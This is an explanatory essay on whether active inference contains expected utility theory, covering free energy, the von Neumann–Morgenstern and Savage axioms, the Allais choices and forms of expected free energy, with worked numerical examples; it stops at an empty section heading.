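# Active inference and expected utility: rational choice when the model is uncertain

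## The claim, and the ideas it rests on

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice in economics. An agent that follows it gives every possible outcome a number, called its utility. For each option, the agent multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability and adds up the products, then picks the option with the largest sum. Active inference is a newer theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues developed from work on how the brain perceives. It treats choice as a kind of statistical inference. The agent works out which plan it is probably following, given a model of the world in which things tend to turn out as it prefers. Some proponents hold that an active inference agent becomes an expected utility maximiser once certain kinds of uncertainty are gone.

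Suppose a bettor is offered two bets. One pays 20 dollars if a fair coin lands heads, and the other pays 20 dollars if it rains tomorrow in a distant city she knows almost nothing about. She can state the coin's odds with confidence but has to guess the chance of rain, and her best guess is also one half. If 20 dollars has utility 1 and nothing has utility 0, each bet has an expected utility of 0.5, which gives her no reason to prefer either. Still, a preference for the coin does not seem foolish. According to *Explicit neural signals reflecting reward uncertainty*, which contrasts roulette wheels with weather forecasts for distant tourist destinations, standard expected utility theory forbids an agent to act differently in the two situations.

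Two claims about active inference bear on this case. The first, the containment claim, is that expected utility theory is a special case of active inference. Friston, Schwartenbeck and colleagues (2013) write in *The anatomy of choice* that "expected utility theory emerges as a special case of free energy minimization". Kuhn (2025) calls this the subsumption thesis and offers examples against it in *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*. He says it matters to economists because mainstream welfare economics adds up the welfare of people it models as expected utility maximisers, and if the claim holds, that model captures only a small part of optimal behaviour.

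Expected utility is linear in probability, meaning that it values a mixture of two gambles at the weighted average of their values. Raising the chance of a prize by one percentage point therefore always adds a hundredth of the prize's utility, whether the chance rises from 0 to 1 per cent or from 50 to 51. This linearity rests on a consistency requirement called the independence axiom. The trade-off claim is that a percentage point no longer adds a fixed amount once the agent is uncertain about its own model of the world. This claim is an interpretation of Friston's position, not a quotation from him.

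The bettor might depart from the simple sum for three different reasons. First, she might value an even chance of 20 dollars at something other than the midpoint between winning and losing, even for the coin, whose odds she knows. Second, she might delay the rain bet until she has phoned someone in the city, because more information would be useful. Third, with nobody to phone, she might prefer the coin because she distrusts the guess that gave her a one-half probability of rain. Only the third reason is distrust of a model, and an argument that establishes either of the others does not establish the third.

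### Entropy and divergence

A probability distribution gives each possible outcome a probability, such as 0.9 for sun and 0.1 for rain, and the probabilities add up to one. The surprise of an outcome is the negative natural logarithm of its probability. Heads on a fair coin has a surprise of 0.693 nats, and a one-in-a-hundred event has a surprise of 4.6 nats. The nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms.

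Entropy is the average surprise of a distribution, and so measures how uncertain it leaves the agent:

$$H[P] = -\sum_x P(x)\,\ln P(x)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 0.693 nats. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.325.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another:

$$D_{KL}[Q\,\|\,P] = \sum_x Q(x)\,\ln\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. It is 0.511 nats from the fair coin to the nine-in-ten coin, and 0.368 nats in the opposite direction. Because the order matters, it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. When active inference compares what an agent predicts with what it prefers, the prediction is Q.

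### Generative models and free energy

Suppose that before betting on the rain, the bettor meets a traveller who has just come from the city, carrying an umbrella. Whether the city is having a wet spell is a hidden state, which affects what the bettor observes but which she cannot observe directly. Her generative model is her probabilistic account of how hidden states (and, where she can intervene, her actions) produce her observations. Friston explains in *The Physics of 'As If'* that such a model always splits into a prior, which gives the probabilities of the causes, and a likelihood, which gives the probabilities of the observations under each cause. Suppose her prior probability of a wet spell is 0.5, and her likelihood is that travellers carry umbrellas with probability 0.8 in a wet spell and 0.2 in a dry one.

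Bayesian updating combines the two. A wet spell with an umbrella has probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and a dry spell with an umbrella has probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. These add up to 0.5, the total probability of an umbrella, so her new belief in a wet spell, the posterior, is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8.

With two hidden states the sum is easy. In a realistic model the agent would have to add up over every possible combination of causes, which soon becomes impossible. Even the small waiting game that Friston and colleagues simulated in 2013, with five hidden states, two actions and sixteen steps, has 10<sup>16</sup> combinations, more than the brain has synapses. Variational free energy is a way round this. The agent takes some manageable belief Q about the hidden states s and scores it against the observation o:

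$$F = \underbrace{D_{KL}[Q(s)\,\|\,P(s)]}_{\text{complexity}} \;-\; \underbrace{E_Q[\ln P(o\mid s)]}_{\text{accuracy}}$$

Complexity is how far the belief has moved from the prior. Accuracy is how well the belief accounts for the observation, on average (E<sub>Q</sub> is the average under Q). Accuracy is never above zero here, because the logarithm of a probability is never above zero. Here are three beliefs the bettor might hold after seeing the umbrella.

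| Belief in a wet spell | Complexity | Accuracy | Free energy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no change) | 0 | −0.916 | 0.916 |
| 0.8 (the Bayesian answer) | 0.193 | −0.500 | 0.693 |
| 1.0 (certainty) | 0.693 | −0.223 | 0.916 |

The Bayesian answer has the lowest free energy, equal to the surprise of seeing the umbrella, which had a probability of one half. The other two beliefs each have a free energy 0.223 nats higher, and this difference is their KL divergence from the correct posterior. Because KL divergence cannot be negative, free energy is an upper bound on surprise, which measures how improbable the observation is under the model. An agent that minimizes free energy arrives at the Bayesian answer, or as close to it as the permitted beliefs allow.

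An agent can be uncertain about its model as well as the hidden state. Friston and Parr (2026), in *The phantastic organ*, distinguish the states of a generative model, which the agent infers, from its parameters, which it learns, and its structure, which it selects. The city's weather is a state, and the figures 0.8 and 0.2 are parameters. The assumption that umbrellas are related to rain is part of the structure, and it may be wrong in a hot country, where people carry them against the sun. Model uncertainty is uncertainty about the parameters and the structure, not the state, and it includes the possibility that no model the agent has thought of is right.

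### From perception to choice

Active inference rests on a more general proposal, the free energy principle. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) introduce it by reversing a familiar question in biology, what things must do in order to exist, and asking "if things exist, what must they do?" Roughly, their answer is that anything that lasts keeps returning to a limited set of characteristic states, as a fish keeps to water. It therefore behaves as if it were keeping its average surprise low, which it can do by keeping its free energy low.

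Friston and colleagues compare the principle to the principle of least action in physics and grant that, as mathematics, it is not falsifiable, but one can test a particular generative model proposed for a particular creature. The principle alone does not determine which bet to take, so the case for or against active inference as an account of rational choice has to rest on what goes into the model and on the rule for ranking plans. The word "belief" does not imply conscious thought here. Friston describes the brain's inference as a mathematical equivalence, in that one can read the brain's dynamics, at a suitable scale, as inference under a generative model.

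The theory developed in stages before it covered choice. Friston and Parr trace it back to the nineteenth-century physicist Hermann von Helmholtz, who regarded perception as unconscious inference, and to predictive coding, which began in 1955 as a technique for compressing data. Researchers applied predictive coding to the retina in the 1980s and to the visual cortex in the 1990s. In the cortical version, higher brain areas send predictions to lower ones, which send back only the errors in those predictions.

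Movement entered the theory through the observation that the brain can get rid of a prediction error in two ways. It can change the prediction, or it can act so that the senses deliver what it predicted. *Predictions not commands* applies this observation to the motor system. On this view, a person raises an arm by predicting the sensations of a raised arm and letting the reflexes make the prediction true.

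That leaves open what the agent should predict. Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, answered this with the mountain-car problem, a standard test in which a car too weak to drive straight up a hill must first back away from it to gain momentum. They replaced the reward with a probability distribution over desired states, built it into the agent's expectations, and let the agent act to fulfil them. The car solved the problem, and they needed no notion of reward, value or utility. They also addressed an objection that they say everybody raises, that an agent trying to avoid surprise should sit in a dark room. They replied that this works only for a while, since hunger and thirst are surprising states for creatures like us. The reply succeeds only because the agent's model already gives being fed and watered a high probability, so the theory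 needs preferences to be built into the agent's expectations.

*The anatomy of choice* made the connection with economics explicit. Friston and colleagues gave the agent a prior belief that it will follow plans that minimise the KL divergence between the final states it can reach and the ones it prefers (their word for a plan is "policy"). The distribution over preferred states is its preference distribution, and the logarithm of that distribution plays the part of utility. The negative of the divergence is the value of a plan, and it splits into two parts:

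$$\text{value of a plan} = \text{entropy of the final states} + \text{expected utility}$$

If the bettor in the coin example has a preference distribution with 0.9 on winning and 0.1 on losing, her utilities are ln 0.9 = −0.105 and ln 0.1 = −2.303, and the expected utility of the bet is −1.204. Adding the coin's entropy, 0.693, gives −0.511, which is the negative of the divergence between the fair coin and the nine-in-ten coin. The expected utility term is what an economist would compute from those utilities. The entropy term is a bonus for keeping outcomes open, and expected utility theory has no comparable term.

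Removing the bonus leaves expected utility, so in that sense the older theory is a special case of the newer one. It is harder to say whether the newer theory really contains the older, because the same paper describes its own scheme as a special case of a more general framework by Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun, who start from utility and add a penalty for processing information. Which theory looks like the special case may depend on which one you start from.

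Later statements of the claim use expected free energy (G), a score for plans that also accounts for what the agent will learn about hidden states. Sajid, Da Costa and colleagues (2021), in *Active inference, Bayesian optimal design, and expected utility*, say that expected utility theory and other special cases appear on "removing particular sources of uncertainty from the problem setting". The claim is still current. Sweeney, Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2025), in *Decision, Inference, and Information*, report that advocates promote active inference as subsuming expected utility theory, optimal control and reinforcement learning.

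These texts give the trade-off claim much less support. The belief updates that Friston and colleagues derived in 2013 assume that the agent knows the parameters of its model, so the entropy bonus applies even when there is no model uncertainty. If the bonus changes how the agent trades probability against utility, it does so for the coin as well. Sajid and colleagues also leave the parameters out of their equations for simplicity, though they add that the same principles apply to them. Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues (2016) come closer to supporting the claim in *Active inference and learning*, where they argue that methods that assign a fixed value to each state of the world fail when the agent cannot tell which state it is in, because a good choice then depends on its beliefs. Their argument concerns uncertainty about states, so a reader has to supply the step from an unknown state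 to an untrustworthy model to reach the trade-off claim.

### Two vocabularies

That step looks shorter than it is partly because decision theory and active inference use the same two words differently. Decision theorists, as *Aging and wisdom* explains, speak of risk when the objective probability of an outcome is known and of ambiguity when it is not, so the coin is risky and the rain is ambiguous. In active inference, risk and ambiguity are the two parts of G, both measured in nats. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* defines risk as the difference between the final states the agent predicts and those it prefers, and ambiguity as the uncertainty about observations that remains given the hidden states. Switching on a light in the dark reduces ambiguity in this sense.

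The examples above suggest that risk and ambiguity mean different things in active inference and economics, although Friston and colleagues called their definitions "largely consistent with the use of risk and ambiguity in economics". The coin has a risk of 0.511 nats for a bettor whose preferences are 0.9 and 0.1, but no risk for one whose preferences are half and half, though to an economist the bet is the same. The umbrella has an ambiguity of 0.500 nats in active inference, but an economist would find no ambiguity in it because its probabilities are known to be exactly 0.8 and 0.2. An economist would find the rain bet ambiguous because the probability of rain is unknown, but its ambiguity in Friston's sense is zero if tomorrow's newspaper will report the city's weather without error.

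In support of the match, Friston and colleagues say that for economists ambiguity reflects uncertainty about the context, such as which lottery (a probability distribution over outcomes, treated as an object of choice) is in play. But if the lottery is the hidden state and its payout is the observation, ambiguity as Friston and colleagues define it measures how unpredictable the payout remains once the agent knows which lottery it faces, and economists call that risk.

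To avoid confusion, *risk term* and *ambiguity term* will refer only to the two parts of G. I will use *unknown probabilities* for what economists call ambiguity, where the agent cannot settle on one probability for each outcome. The exception is *ambiguity aversion*, which is too well established to rename and keeps its economic meaning of a preference for bets with known probabilities over bets with unknown ones. *Risk aversion* also has its economic meaning. Someone who takes 10 dollars for sure over an even chance of 20 is risk averse, and she can still be maximising expected utility exactly.

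## How expected utility theory trades probability against utility

In the eighteenth century Daniel Bernoulli proposed that people choose between gambles by their average utility. Critics objected that he gave no reason why the average alone should decide, when the spread of possible results might also matter, as Leonard Savage (1972) recounts in *Foundations of Statistics*. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern supplied a reason in 1944. They proved that any agent whose preferences between lotteries meet certain conditions, or axioms, chooses as if maximising expected utility. Paul Samuelson was at first a severe critic, according to Moscati (2016) in *Retrospectives*, but the theory dominated the economics of individual choice for about four decades from the early 1950s.

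Independence matters most here because it is the axiom that makes expected utility linear in probability. If uncertainty about a model changes the rate at which an agent trades probability against utility, the agent must violate independence or another of the theory's axioms.

### The axioms

A lottery gives each possible prize, such as nothing, a dinner or a week's holiday, a probability that the agent knows. She can also mix two lotteries by spinning a wheel to decide which one to play. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, uses an example in which an agent plays one lottery with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.4. If the first lottery gives the three prizes probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and the second gives them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the mixture gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Treating the mixture as just another lottery assumes that the agent cares only about the prize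 she ends up with, not how many draws it takes, and that she can calculate the combined probabilities, as MIT OpenCourseWare's *Decision Making under Risk* makes explicit.

Completeness requires that, for any two lotteries, she either prefers one or ranks them equal. Transitivity requires that if she ranks p at least as high as q, and q at least as high as r, she ranks p at least as high as r. The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump. Someone who prefers a film to a dinner, a book to a film and a dinner to a book will pay a little for each swap. If she starts with the dinner, after three swaps she has the dinner again and less money.

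Continuity excludes prizes that are infinitely better or worse than others. If an agent ranks p above q and q above r, some mixture of p and r must be better than q, and some other mixture must be worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) points out that the many people who find this hard to accept when r is death and p is only ten dollars better than q would still cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill they had dropped, despite a very small chance of being killed by a car.

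Independence concerns mixtures with a common part. For any lotteries p, q and r, and any probability a above zero,

$$p \succeq q \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad a\,p + (1-a)\,r \;\succeq\; a\,q + (1-a)\,r$$

where ⪰ means "ranks at least as high as". Suppose the agent prefers a dinner to a 5 per cent chance of the holiday. Now someone tosses a coin. On heads she gets whichever of the two she has picked, and on tails she gets the holiday. Tails brings the same result whatever she picked, so it gives her no reason to pick differently.

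### From independence to linearity

The proof that these axioms lead to expected utility works by comparing every lottery with a simple one that gives the best prize with some probability t and the worst prize otherwise.

1. Because the agent can rank all the prizes without going round in circles, there is a best one and a worst one, here the holiday and nothing. By independence, no lottery over these prizes is better than the holiday for certain or worse than nothing for certain.
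2. Also by independence, she prefers a yardstick with a higher t to one with a lower t.
3. By continuity, every lottery p has exactly one yardstick that she ranks equal to it. Call the t of that yardstick U(p), the value of p. If she ranks the dinner equal to a 10 per cent chance of the holiday, the dinner has a value of 0.1.
4. Now mix p and q, playing p with probability a. Independence lets her replace p inside the mixture with its yardstick, and then q with its own, without changing how she ranks the whole. What is left is a lottery between the holiday and nothing, in which the holiday has probability aU(p) + (1−a)U(q).

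That lottery is itself a yardstick, so its t is the value of the mixture:

$$U\big(a\,p + (1-a)\,q\big) = a\,U(p) + (1-a)\,U(q)$$

So a lottery's value is linear in probability. Every lottery is a mixture of prizes received for certain, so applying the equation repeatedly gives U(p) = Σ p(x)u(x), where u(x) is the value of getting prize x for certain.

Suppose a ticket gives a 50 per cent chance of the dinner, a 20 per cent chance of the holiday and a 30 per cent chance of nothing. The agent can exchange the 50 per cent chance of the dinner for a 5 per cent chance of the holiday and a 45 per cent chance of nothing. The ticket is then worth the same to her as a 25 per cent chance of the holiday, so its value is 0.25.

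Completeness, transitivity and continuity are enough to give every lottery a score that varies smoothly with its probabilities. They do not guarantee step 4, and without it the score can bend in any way. The mathematics is not in dispute, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject an axiom. Li checked a proof in the proof assistant Lean, and Parsert and Kaliszyk (2026), in *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, used another, Isabelle, to show that the axioms are both necessary and sufficient for an expected utility to exist.

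### The exchange rate

Multiplying the agent's values by ten gives the holiday a utility of 10, the dinner 1 and nothing 0. A 10 per cent chance of the holiday, with nothing otherwise, is then worth as much as the dinner for certain. The same exchange holds inside any larger lottery. If a ticket offers a 40 per cent chance of the dinner, she can swap that for a 4 per cent chance of the holiday and a 36 per cent chance of nothing without changing the ticket's expected utility, whatever the other 60 per cent holds. Moving one percentage point of probability from nothing to the holiday always adds as much expected utility as moving ten points from nothing to the dinner.

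A graph can show this, with the chance of the dinner on the horizontal axis and the chance of the holiday on the vertical axis. Each point is a lottery, with any remaining probability assigned to getting nothing. The lotteries that the agent ranks equal to a certain dinner lie on a line from 1 on the horizontal axis to 0.1 on the vertical axis. Those she ranks equal to a half chance of the dinner lie on a lower line, from 0.5 on the horizontal axis to 0.05 on the vertical axis. Both lines fall one unit for every ten they run across, and that slope is the exchange rate.

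The independence axiom makes these indifference lines straight, because mixing two lotteries that the agent ranks equal gives a third that she ranks equal to both. It also makes them parallel, because mixing every lottery on a line with the same chance of nothing moves the line towards the corner without tilting it, and she ranks the new lotteries equal too. If the lines were straight but fanned out, the trade-off rate would depend on where in the graph she started.

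Even a simple preference can violate expected utility theory. MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of a diner who always chooses the lottery in which the chance of steak is closest to one half. He prefers an even chance of steak to no chance of it. Mixing each option half and half with certain steak raises the chances to three quarters and one half, which reverses his preference. His choices are complete and transitive, and they vary smoothly with the probabilities, but no set of utilities for steak and the alternative reproduces them. The entropy bonus in *The anatomy of choice* is a preference of this kind.

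### What the numbers mean

The figures 0, 1 and 10 depend on two arbitrary choices, the zero point and the size of the unit. Adding the same constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change any choice. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a traveller ranks Bangkok equal to a lottery with a three-quarter chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam, so Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. It is 0.75 if Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, and 4 if Amsterdam has 1 and Cardiff 5.

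The zero and unit of a temperature scale can be chosen just as freely. Just as it makes no sense to call a day at 20 degrees Celsius twice as hot as one at 10, it makes no sense to call the holiday ten times as good as the dinner. We can say that the step from nothing to the holiday is ten times the step from nothing to the dinner, because that ratio stays the same whatever zero and unit we choose. The numbers also can't be compared between people. Two travellers may agree on every lottery over the three cities even though one would love Cardiff and the other only finds it the least bad of the three.

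Other changes to the scale do alter choices. Squaring the utilities to get 0, 1 and 100 keeps the prizes in the same order, but the dinner is now worth only a 1 per cent chance of the holiday. The choice of unit also matters if an agent adds a quantity with its own unit to expected utility. For example, an agent that adds an entropy bonus, measured in nats, may choose differently if it doubles its utilities but not the bonus.

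### Risk aversion

The theory places no restriction on how utility depends on money. Suppose the bettor's utility is the square root of the number of dollars she wins. Twenty dollars then has a utility of 4.47, and an even chance of winning it has an expected utility of half that, 2.24, which is the utility of 5 dollars. Five dollars is her certainty equivalent for the bet, the sure sum she ranks equal to it. She is risk averse because this is less than the 10 dollars the bet pays on average. The same is true of anyone for whom each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before.

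It is easy to mistake this for a nonlinear attitude to probability.

| Chance of 20 dollars | Expected utility | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.12 | $1.25 |
| 50% | 2.24 | $5.00 |
| 75% | 3.35 | $11.25 |
| 100% | 4.47 | $20.00 |

Each extra 25 points of probability adds the same 1.12 to her expected utility, but the sum she would accept rises by $1.25, then $3.75, $6.25 and $8.75. These steps grow entirely because of the square root in her utility function, not because she cares more about a percentage point when the chance is already high. Her indifference lines are still straight and parallel, and she still satisfies independence.

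Curvature also explains the only kind of aversion to spread that the theory allows. The bettor values 25 dollars for certain the same as an even chance of 100 dollars or nothing, although the gamble pays 50 on average. The certain 25 dollars has a utility of 5, and the gamble, with an even chance of utility 10 or 0, also averages 5. She dislikes spread in money but is indifferent to spread in utility. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) describes this indifference as a general feature of perfectly rational agents, who regard two actions with the same expected utility as equal, however much their variances differ. This also answers Bernoulli's critics, because the axioms guarantee a utility function whose average determines every choice, so the variance of utility has no further effect.

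The distinction affects comparisons with active inference. Kuhn complains that the most direct comparison sets utility equal to reward, which makes the expected utility agent indifferent to risk. If the active inference agent is then more cautious, the difference may be due to this linear utility curve, which expected utility theory does not require. Savage likewise notes that diminishing marginal utility has no fundamental role in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theory, and that marginal utility may increase over some ranges of wealth.

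### Savage's extension

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies to the coin bet because the probabilities are given. In most choices outside a casino, as in the bet on rain in the distant city, nobody supplies them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a mountaineer who has good weather statistics for the region but must still decide how far to trust the way they were collected and whether they apply to the day of her climb.

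In a book first published in 1954, Savage showed how to do without probabilities that are given in advance. His theory has states of the world, which the agent is uncertain about and cannot control, and outcomes, which she cares about. An act assigns an outcome to every state. For example, going out without an umbrella assigns a wet walk to rain and a comfortable one to dry weather. The theory derives both the agent's probabilities and her utilities from how she ranks acts.

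Savage based his central axiom on the sure-thing principle, which he illustrated with a businessman who is thinking of buying a property and believes the next presidential election matters to its value. The businessman would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and he would also buy if he knew the Democrat would win, so he decides to buy. Savage turned this reasoning into a formal condition on acts. If two acts have the same outcome whenever some event fails to occur, the agent's ranking of them must not depend on what that shared outcome is. This condition is the counterpart for acts of the independence axiom for lotteries.

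Savage derives a person's probabilities from the bets she prefers. If, for the same prize, she would rather bet on rain than on getting two heads in two tosses of a fair coin, she considers rain more likely. If she would also rather bet on getting at least one head than on rain, her probability for rain lies between a quarter and three quarters. Longer runs of tosses can narrow this range as far as one likes, and one of Savage's axioms guarantees that events fine enough for this always exist. Other axioms ensure that her bets reflect only her beliefs. The size of the prize must not affect which event she prefers to bet on, and she must value an outcome equally in every state. Savage illustrates this last requirement with a person who has to buy either a bathing suit or a tennis racket before a picnic. Which is better depends on whether the picnic is near water, so the outcome has to be something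 like a refreshing swim with friends rather than owning the suit.

Savage proved that an agent who satisfies all his axioms ranks acts by expected utility, with exactly one probability distribution over the states and a utility function that is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. The fixed exchange rate between probability and utility therefore also applies when the probabilities are not given in advance. Once the bettor's preferences give rain a probability of one half, an extra percentage point of probability for rain is worth as much to her as an extra point for heads, however she arrived at the half. If she prefers betting on the coin to betting on rain and also to betting against rain, as people do in Daniel Ellsberg's urn problems, then no probability of rain fits her choices and she has violated an axiom.

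The sure-thing principle is reasonable only if the choice of act does not affect how likely the states are, which matters for any theory in which actions change the world. A smoker who divides the future into "I die young" and "I live long" might decide to go on smoking because it is more enjoyable in either case, even though smoking makes the first case more likely. Savage would have her describe the states differently, for instance by how her body would react to tobacco. Richard Jeffrey's 1965 theory instead weights each outcome by its probability given the act, and does without the sure-thing principle. A generative model likewise supplies probabilities that depend on the act.

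### The Allais choices

The best-known challenge to independence came from the French economist Maurice Allais in the early 1950s. Savage presents it as two choices. The first is between 500,000 dollars for certain (Gamble 1) and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of 2,500,000 dollars, an 89 per cent chance of 500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing (Gamble 2). The second is between an 11 per cent chance of 500,000 (Gamble 3) and a 10 per cent chance of 2,500,000 (Gamble 4), with nothing otherwise. Many people choose Gamble 1 and Gamble 4. They do not want to risk a certain fortune for a larger one, but when they will probably win nothing anyway, they choose the larger prize.

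No utility function allows both choices. Let winning nothing have a utility of 0, winning 500,000 dollars a utility of u, and winning 2,500,000 dollars a utility of 1. Preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 means that u is greater than 0.1 + 0.89u, so u must be above 10/11. Preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 means that 0.1 is greater than 0.11u, so u must be below 10/11. Risk aversion can't explain both choices, because it only changes the value of u, and no value meets both conditions.

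Moving from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 takes 11 percentage points of probability from the 500,000-dollar prize, giving 10 to the larger prize and 1 to winning nothing. Moving from Gamble 3 to Gamble 4 makes the same trade. The choices conflict because people refuse this trade when the 500,000 dollars is certain but accept it when winning is unlikely.

Savage chose Gambles 1 and 4 when he first saw the problem, but changed his mind after imagining a lottery with a hundred numbered tickets.

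| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

In both choices, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble is taken, so Savage considered only the first eleven tickets, for which the two choices are identical. He found that he would not give up $500,000 for 10-to-1 odds in favour of winning $2,500,000, so he switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. He felt that he had corrected an error. He compared it to a man buying a car for $2,134.56 who is tempted to add a radio because the total of $2,228.41 seems hardly more, until he realises that he would never spend $93.85 on a radio for a car he already owned.

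This shows how someone who accepts the sure-thing principle can reason himself out of the Allais choices. It gives much less reason to change to someone who looks at the same table and still wants Gambles 1 and 4. Savage accepted this, writing that a person who keeps such preferences after thorough deliberation must abandon or modify the principle. The table also depends on Savage's choice of which tickets carry which prizes, since Allais specified only probabilities. *Reconsiderations in the foundations of decision under uncertainty* (1987) suggests moving the dispute from independence to transitivity and to the principle that preferences between uncertain acts should depend only on the probability each act gives to each outcome. An agent who fears regret may reject that principle, because her regret depends on what the other gamble would have paid on the same draw.

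Other defenders keep the axioms and redescribe the outcomes. Winning nothing after turning down a guaranteed $500,000 is arguably worse than winning nothing on a long shot, because it comes with regret. If the two are different outcomes, the Allais choices no longer conflict with expected utility. But redescribing outcomes can reconcile the theory with any counterexample. Savage saw this danger too. A pilot who risks his life on a stunt may want to show colleagues his courage, but if one keeps adding motives until every choice fits, the theory becomes a tautology. Defenders of the theory also argue that people who violate independence will choose inconsistently over time.

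Some philosophers prefer to change the rule. Lara Buchak weakens the sure-thing principle and adds a function for how willing an agent is to risk something bad for a chance of something good. H. Orri Stefánsson and Richard Bradley explicitly give up the fixed exchange rate by letting the value of a change in an outcome's probability depend on the starting probability. In both proposals the agent can know every probability exactly, as in the Allais choices, so a varying exchange rate is not by itself evidence that an agent distrusts its model.

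### What each version takes as given

Von Neumann and Morgenstern take the probabilities as given. Their theorem specifies how an agent should combine them with utilities. If the probabilities are wrong, her expected utilities will be wrong too, even if she satisfies every axiom.

Savage takes the list of states as given. His agent assigns a probability to each state but cannot express a suspicion that the list is incomplete. Savage admitted that he could not formulate rules for choosing a "small world" in which to set up a decision, and thought the choice might be a matter of judgment and experience. His axioms also commit the agent to a single prior, determined by her preferences, even when she has little evidence for it.

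Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, takes a more modest view of the theory. He treats an analysis by subjective expected utility as an argument by analogy, which compares the decision to a gambler's in a pure game of chance and may or may not be convincing. The coin bet is already a game of chance, so it hardly needs the analogy. The strength of the analogy for rain in a distant city depends on whether the bettor has reason to treat her guess of one half like the odds on a roulette wheel.

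## How an active inference agent chooses

An active inference agent has a generative model and a preference distribution in place of the probabilities and utilities of expected utility theory. It favours plans with low expected free energy, written G. In most of this literature, a plan is a sequence of actions fixed in advance. The agent in *The anatomy of choice* scored a plan only by how far the final states it predicted were from those it preferred. G also depends on how clearly the agent will be able to observe the states it reaches.

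### Goals as probabilities

Suppose a courier wants to leave a parcel at the right door. Her preference distribution gives the right door a probability of 0.9 and the wrong door 0.1. These are the bettor's numbers for winning and losing, so the utilities are again −0.105 and −2.303, a difference of 2.197 nats. Utilities can also be converted into preferences. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) treats the preference distribution as proportional to the exponential of the reward. If the rewards are 2.197 for the right door and 0 for the wrong one, their exponentials are 9 and 1. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.9 and 0.1 again.

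Any finite list of utilities therefore has a matching preference distribution. The unit of utility is arbitrary in expected utility theory, but it matters in active inference. Doubling all the utilities would change the courier's preferences from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.988 and 0.012, which is a different goal.

It is less clear what the 0.9 represents. Proponents often describe it as a belief. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* attributes an optimism bias to the agent and defines a preference as "something an agent (believes it) is likely to work towards". *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) still describes preferred outcomes as prior beliefs. If the 0.9 is literally a belief, a courier whose model gives the right door a high probability whatever she does will also be too ready to read a blurred number as the right one.

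Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, avoid the problem by giving the agent two models: an accurate one for perceiving and predicting, and a temporary copy, biased towards its goals, for judging its plans. Champion, Bowman and colleagues, in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, similarly separate a forecast distribution from a target distribution. They point out that some older papers used the same symbol for preferences and for the probability of an observation under the model, and even equated the two. Separating the two distributions allows the courier to expect to end up at the wrong door while still preferring the right one.

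### Two forms of expected free energy

For each plan π, the courier's model predicts the states she will reach, Q(s|π). Her sensor model, P(o|s), gives the probability of each observation in each state. Her preferences are a joint distribution over observations and states, written with a tilde. In this notation, the definition that Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2020), in *Sophisticated Inference*, use is

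$$G(\pi) = E_Q\big[\ln Q(s\mid\pi) - \ln \tilde P(o,s)\big]$$

where the average is over the states and observations she predicts under the plan.

The joint preference for a state and an observation is the preference for the state multiplied by the preference for the observation given that state. Assume that in any state the courier wants whatever observations that state naturally produces, so that the preference for an observation given a state is just P(o|s). Then

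$$G(\pi) = \underbrace{D_{KL}\big[Q(s\mid\pi)\,\|\,\tilde P(s)\big]}_{\text{risk term}} + \underbrace{E_Q\big[H[P(o\mid s)]\big]}_{\text{ambiguity term}}$$

The joint preference is also the preference for the observation multiplied by the preference for the state given that observation. To use this version, add and subtract the logarithm of Q(s|o,π), which is what the courier would believe about the state after following the plan and observing o:

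$$G(\pi) = -\underbrace{E_Q[\ln \tilde P(o)]}_{\text{expected log preference}} - \underbrace{E_Q\big[D_{KL}[Q(s\mid o,\pi)\,\|\,Q(s\mid\pi)]\big]}_{\text{expected information gain}} + \underbrace{E_Q\big[D_{KL}[Q(s\mid o,\pi)\,\|\,\tilde P(s\mid o)]\big]}_{\text{remainder}}$$

The expected log preference corresponds to expected utility. The expected information gain is how far the courier expects the observation to move her beliefs about the state. The remainder compares two beliefs she could hold after the same observation, one starting from the states she predicted and the other from the states she preferred. Leaving out the remainder gives the information-gain form of G, which is minus the sum of the expected information gain and the expected log preference.

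The information-gain form equals risk plus ambiguity only when the remainder is zero. This happens if every observation reveals the state exactly, because both beliefs are then certain, or if the predicted states already match the preferred ones. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* treats the remainder as approximately zero. Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, write an inequality instead, because the remainder is never negative, so leaving it out can only lower the score. Champion and colleagues show that the information-gain form always equals a slightly different sum, whose risk term compares predicted and preferred observations rather than states.

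### The courier's choice

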